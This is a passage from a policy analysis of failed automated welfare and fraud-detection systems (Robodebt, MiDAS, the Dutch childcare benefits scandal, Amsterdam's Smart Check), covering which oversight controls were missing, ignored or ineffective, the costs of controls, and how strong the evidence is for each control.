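The main control missing from Robodebt was human investigation. Officials had matched the same two sets of records before the scheme, but staff had investigated the mismatches. The government removed that step and left people to prove they owed nothing. It also kept the method secret, so most people could not see that averaging had produced their debt.

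Other controls existed but did not stop the scheme. By February 2017, some people had won appeals at an independent tribunal. Carney argues that the government avoided appealing against these rulings to keep them from becoming public. The winners escaped their debts, but the scheme kept sending the same kind of demand to other people. The ombudsman investigated but did not examine whether averaging was lawful, and parliamentary committees lacked the staff and expert advice to find the flaw. After more than three years, a court case over whether averaging was lawful ended the scheme.

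The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, but only two deal directly with automated decision-making. Those two propose a consistent legal framework, under which agencies would publish their business rules and algorithms, and a body that can audit automated systems. Most of the rest concern ordinary administration. For example, the report recommends that senior officials be told about tribunal rulings that raise significant legal issues, and that government lawyers either finish draft advice within three months or record why they did not.

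Carney tested the resulting reforms by imagining a new scheme that was lawful but had Robodebt's other faults. He concluded that individuals would now have a better chance of getting their own debts corrected, but that the reforms did little about the causes of faults that affect everyone. The government rejected a recommendation to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, so that secrecy could still hide how a scheme works. From 10 December 2026, privacy law may require agencies to disclose that they automate decisions, but not how they automate them.

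This is informed speculation, since no second Robodebt has tested the reforms. The commissioner herself wrote in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that preventing a repeat would depend on "the will of the government of the day".

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS from October 2013 to find fraud, decide cases and collect the money. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the process. When the system found a discrepancy between a claim and an employer's records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 or 14 days, the system recorded the case as deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also wrote that the mistake was unintentional.

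The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the plaintiffs, had stopped claiming benefits in 2013 and did not answer a questionnaire that the system posted to her online account in 2014. In 2015, the agency demanded $7,095 from her, plus a penalty of $28,380.

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state then reviewed some of them and found that 93% were wrong. That figure applies only to the reviewed cases, though many accounts give it as the system's overall error rate. If about 40,000 people were innocent and each had one case, the overall rate would be closer to 75%. Another common figure, 92%, comes from appeals, which claimants were more likely to file if they had good reason to object.

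Even the lowest of these rates would have been easy to detect. If three-quarters of the fraud findings were wrong, a random sample of 20 would contain about 15 wrong ones. One caseworker could have checked all 20 in a day or two, as long as the agency had the original records, so cost does not explain why the agency did not check.

The agency's consultant, CSG, had also suggested that the system only recommend a decision, which an examiner would review. But CSG wanted examiners to get a manager's approval before they disagreed with the system, and it advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Under those conditions, examiners might have approved most of the false findings anyway.

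Staff decided some cases, but they followed the same rules as the software. An examiner had opened Cahoo's case, yet Cahoo's silence still led to a finding of fraud. Human review helps only if the reviewer can look at the evidence and depart from a bad rule. This also limits a common lesson from Robodebt. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who summarised the Australian inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". An official who had to divide annual income by 26 would have raised the same false debts as the computer, but more slowly.

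Michigan's appeals process worked badly for similar reasons to Idaho's. Many people did not learn of the accusation until the 30-day deadline to appeal had passed. Those who did appeal added to a backlog of more than 26,000 cases by April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The backlog included other disputes, but it should still have prompted someone to check the system. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions four months later.

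External auditors reported too late to have caused the shutdown. The state auditor's reports came out in 2016, and the federal Labor Department's criticism also came after the shutdown, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 appeal ruling. Legal action had more effect afterward. In a settlement, the state agreed to suspend collections and review past decisions, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer had identified.

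### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The tax authority used a model trained on past applications to select applications for an official to check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory.

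The model was only part of the problem. Investigators also targeted groups of parents because they suspected the agencies that arranged the parents' childcare. When officials found even a small error, they often demanded the whole year's benefit back. A more accurate model would have sent fewer innocent parents to an investigator, but the repayment rule would have been just as harsh.

The clearest missing control was a proper check of whether the model discriminated. Internal warnings, including a legal adviser's memo in 2017, were ignored. Parents could go to court, but this gave them little help for years because the highest administrative court upheld the strict repayment rule until 2019. Carney, drawing on research by the Dutch legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, links such failures in several countries to secrecy, complicated appeals, a lack of legal aid and political pressure to be tough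 on claimants.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Human investigation of mismatches; a public explanation of averaging | A check of fraud findings against the evidence; adequate notice | An effective check for discrimination |
| Present but ignored | Tribunal rulings for individual claimants | The consultant's advice to have an examiner review decisions | Internal legal warnings |
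| Present but ineffective | The ombudsman and parliamentary committees | Staff who followed the same rules as the software; appeals that many people missed | Court review until 2019 |

### Whether today's rules would cover these systems

Robodebt and MiDAS both ran on rules that people had written. The Michigan court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Only the Dutch system included a model that learned from data.

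| System | US memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act | Canada's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No | Probably not | Probably |
| MiDAS | No | Probably not | Probably |
| Dutch risk model | Yes | Yes, as high-risk | Yes |

M-25-21 excludes systems that run only on human-written rules, and the EU's AI Act has a similar exclusion. If an American agency rebuilt MiDAS, M-25-21 would therefore not require a test, an impact assessment or an appeal process, though other law might still stop the agency. In Europe, the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions regardless of the technology used. Canada's directive would probably cover both systems because they replaced an official's judgment about whether someone had been overpaid or had lied.

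It would make more sense to exempt fixed rules with minor effects than to exempt all fixed rules. Government software contains an enormous number of them, and an impact assessment for each would waste time. A programmer who checks a fixed rule can also find the mistake by reading it, which is rarely possible with a complex model. But someone has to do the checking, and a rule that is easy to read can still have unfair effects. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months, which could exclude women on maternity leave.

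### Systems that a control stopped

Amsterdam offers the best example of safeguards stopping a harmful system early. The city built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for further investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model learned from historical data, used 15 data points and passed its selections to an employee for checking. The city promised to decide after a pilot whether this approach was better for residents.

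The first version gave biased results in testing, so the city revised it. When the city tried the new version on real applications, some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system. This account comes from the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city let the journalists examine the system by giving them several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated applicants.

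Two controls seem to have mattered. The city measured the model's effects on different groups, and it did so again on live applications after the first repair. If it had stopped testing after the revision, it might have launched a model it mistakenly believed it had fixed. This is a good reason to be wary of the American exemption for pilots, since a pilot without proper measurement could miss this kind of fault.

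The case is limited evidence. Amsterdam wanted to show that it could use AI ethically, so it may have been more willing to scrap the model than a city that only needed to save money. Scrapping it also left selection to other methods, which may also be biased. The city would have to measure those methods in the same way to show that residents were better off.

Rotterdam, another Dutch city, also dropped a welfare-fraud model, but its safeguards did not stop the model before it had scored people in a way that disproportionately affected migrant mothers in deprived areas. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes describe this effect in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* and argue that the city could have found the bias before launch by examining the model's categories. This is plausible, but a category that reveals bias is easier to recognise after journalists have published the results.

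Veterans Affairs also stopped a project early, retiring its suicide-prevention tool SoKAT after a comparison with existing methods. Nobody showed that the tool would have harmed veterans, so the comparison may have prevented wasted spending rather than harm.

The tools that American agencies withdrew around the April 2026 deadline are weaker evidence that the rules reduce failed deployments, because an agency that switches off a tool over incomplete paperwork may have stopped either a dangerous system or a useful one.

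### What the controls cost

The cost of delay is the easiest to estimate. Suppose the benefits agency's model would find 300 more overpayments a month than caseworkers do now, at an average of £600 each. A three-month review would postpone the recovery of £540,000, though the agency might still recover some of it later. If the agency skipped the review and let the model send letters by itself, the model would send 14,850 wrongful demands in those three months.

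A review can do more harm than good when a tool is useful and has few risks. If a language model helped staff answer routine letters a week sooner, a three-month review would leave thousands of people waiting longer for no benefit. Useful tools that agencies never adopt are also as hard to count as failures that never happen. When an official drops a promising idea because of the forms, there is no record of the people it would have helped.

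An agency can fail by checking claims too little as well as by accusing too many people of fraud. Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reported that Michigan's unemployment agency paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022. Those were pandemic years, and nothing links the payments to the end of automatic fraud decisions in 2015.

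Controls are worth their cost if:

reduction in the chance of failure × cost of a failure > cost of the controls, including delay

Robodebt cost government agencies A$971 million, not counting refunds and compensation, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. If proper testing and legal review had cost, say, A$5 million, they would have paid for themselves on that figure alone by cutting the chance of failure by about half a percentage point. A A$20,000 review of a mail-sorting tool whose failure would cost A$50,000 would have to cut the chance of failure by 40 percentage points to pay for itself. The comparison supports strict rules for a few dangerous uses and light ones for the rest, provided agencies classify them honestly.

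Staff time is harder to judge because agencies rarely publish the hours they spend on compliance. Staff at the benefits agency find errors when they recheck letters, but copying the same description into an assessment, a register and an inventory probably reveals very few.

Rules might also save time by making staff more willing to use AI. According to GAO, the US Department of Defense's 2022 strategy argued that responsible AI builds trust and that trust speeds adoption. This is reasonable, since a caseworker who has seen a model's test results has less reason to avoid it. But showing that it is correct would require figures on adoption with and without the safeguards.

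### Which controls have the best evidence

The table ranks the controls by how strongly the cases and research link them to fewer or smaller failures. A low-ranked control has weak evidence behind it but may still be useful.

| Control | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Court challenges | Ended Robodebt and the Dutch SyRI system; led Michigan to suspend collections | Strong evidence that they can stop a system, usually after years of harm |
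| Live trials, with results by group and a comparison with existing methods | Amsterdam dropped Smart Check; Veterans Affairs dropped SoKAT | Moderate: clear cases, but few of them |
| Case review by people with independent records | Allegheny County's child-welfare staff corrected many scores that were too low, but fewer that were too high | Moderate and mixed |
| Individual appeals | Corrected some debts under Robodebt and MiDAS, but neither agency promptly fixed the system | Weak for preventing repeated errors |
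| Audits | Exposed missing safeguards and documented MiDAS's errors after the shutdown | Weak for preventing failures |
| Impact assessments and public inventories | No clear case in which the document itself stopped a harmful system | None either way |
| Risk registers, signed risk acceptance, waivers and operator training | No measured effect on failures in live government systems | None either way |

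The evidence is strongest for courts, because it is easy to see when a ruling led to a shutdown. However, courts are a poor substitute for testing, since they usually can't act until someone has been harmed. Live trials have the second-strongest evidence, but governments would do better to spend money on them, because trials can stop a system before it reaches most of the public.

The paper controls are the hardest to assess because they work by influencing what people do. An impact assessment may have prompted the test that later stopped a system, but people would credit the test. A signed acceptance may make an official more careful without leaving evidence. It is also possible that neither has any effect, and that the agencies that complete the forms well were already careful.

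Governments could test whether a control reduces failed deployments by introducing it in stages. The Office of Management and Budget might randomly choose half of the new high-impact uses for an outside review in the first year and extend the requirement to the rest in the second. Independent caseworkers would then recheck a sample of decisions from every system, without knowing which systems had been reviewed. Comparing wrongful decisions between the two groups would be more informative than waiting for whole systems to fail, because each system makes thousands of decisions. The study would still need dozens of systems, since one faulty model can make the same mistake in every case it handles.
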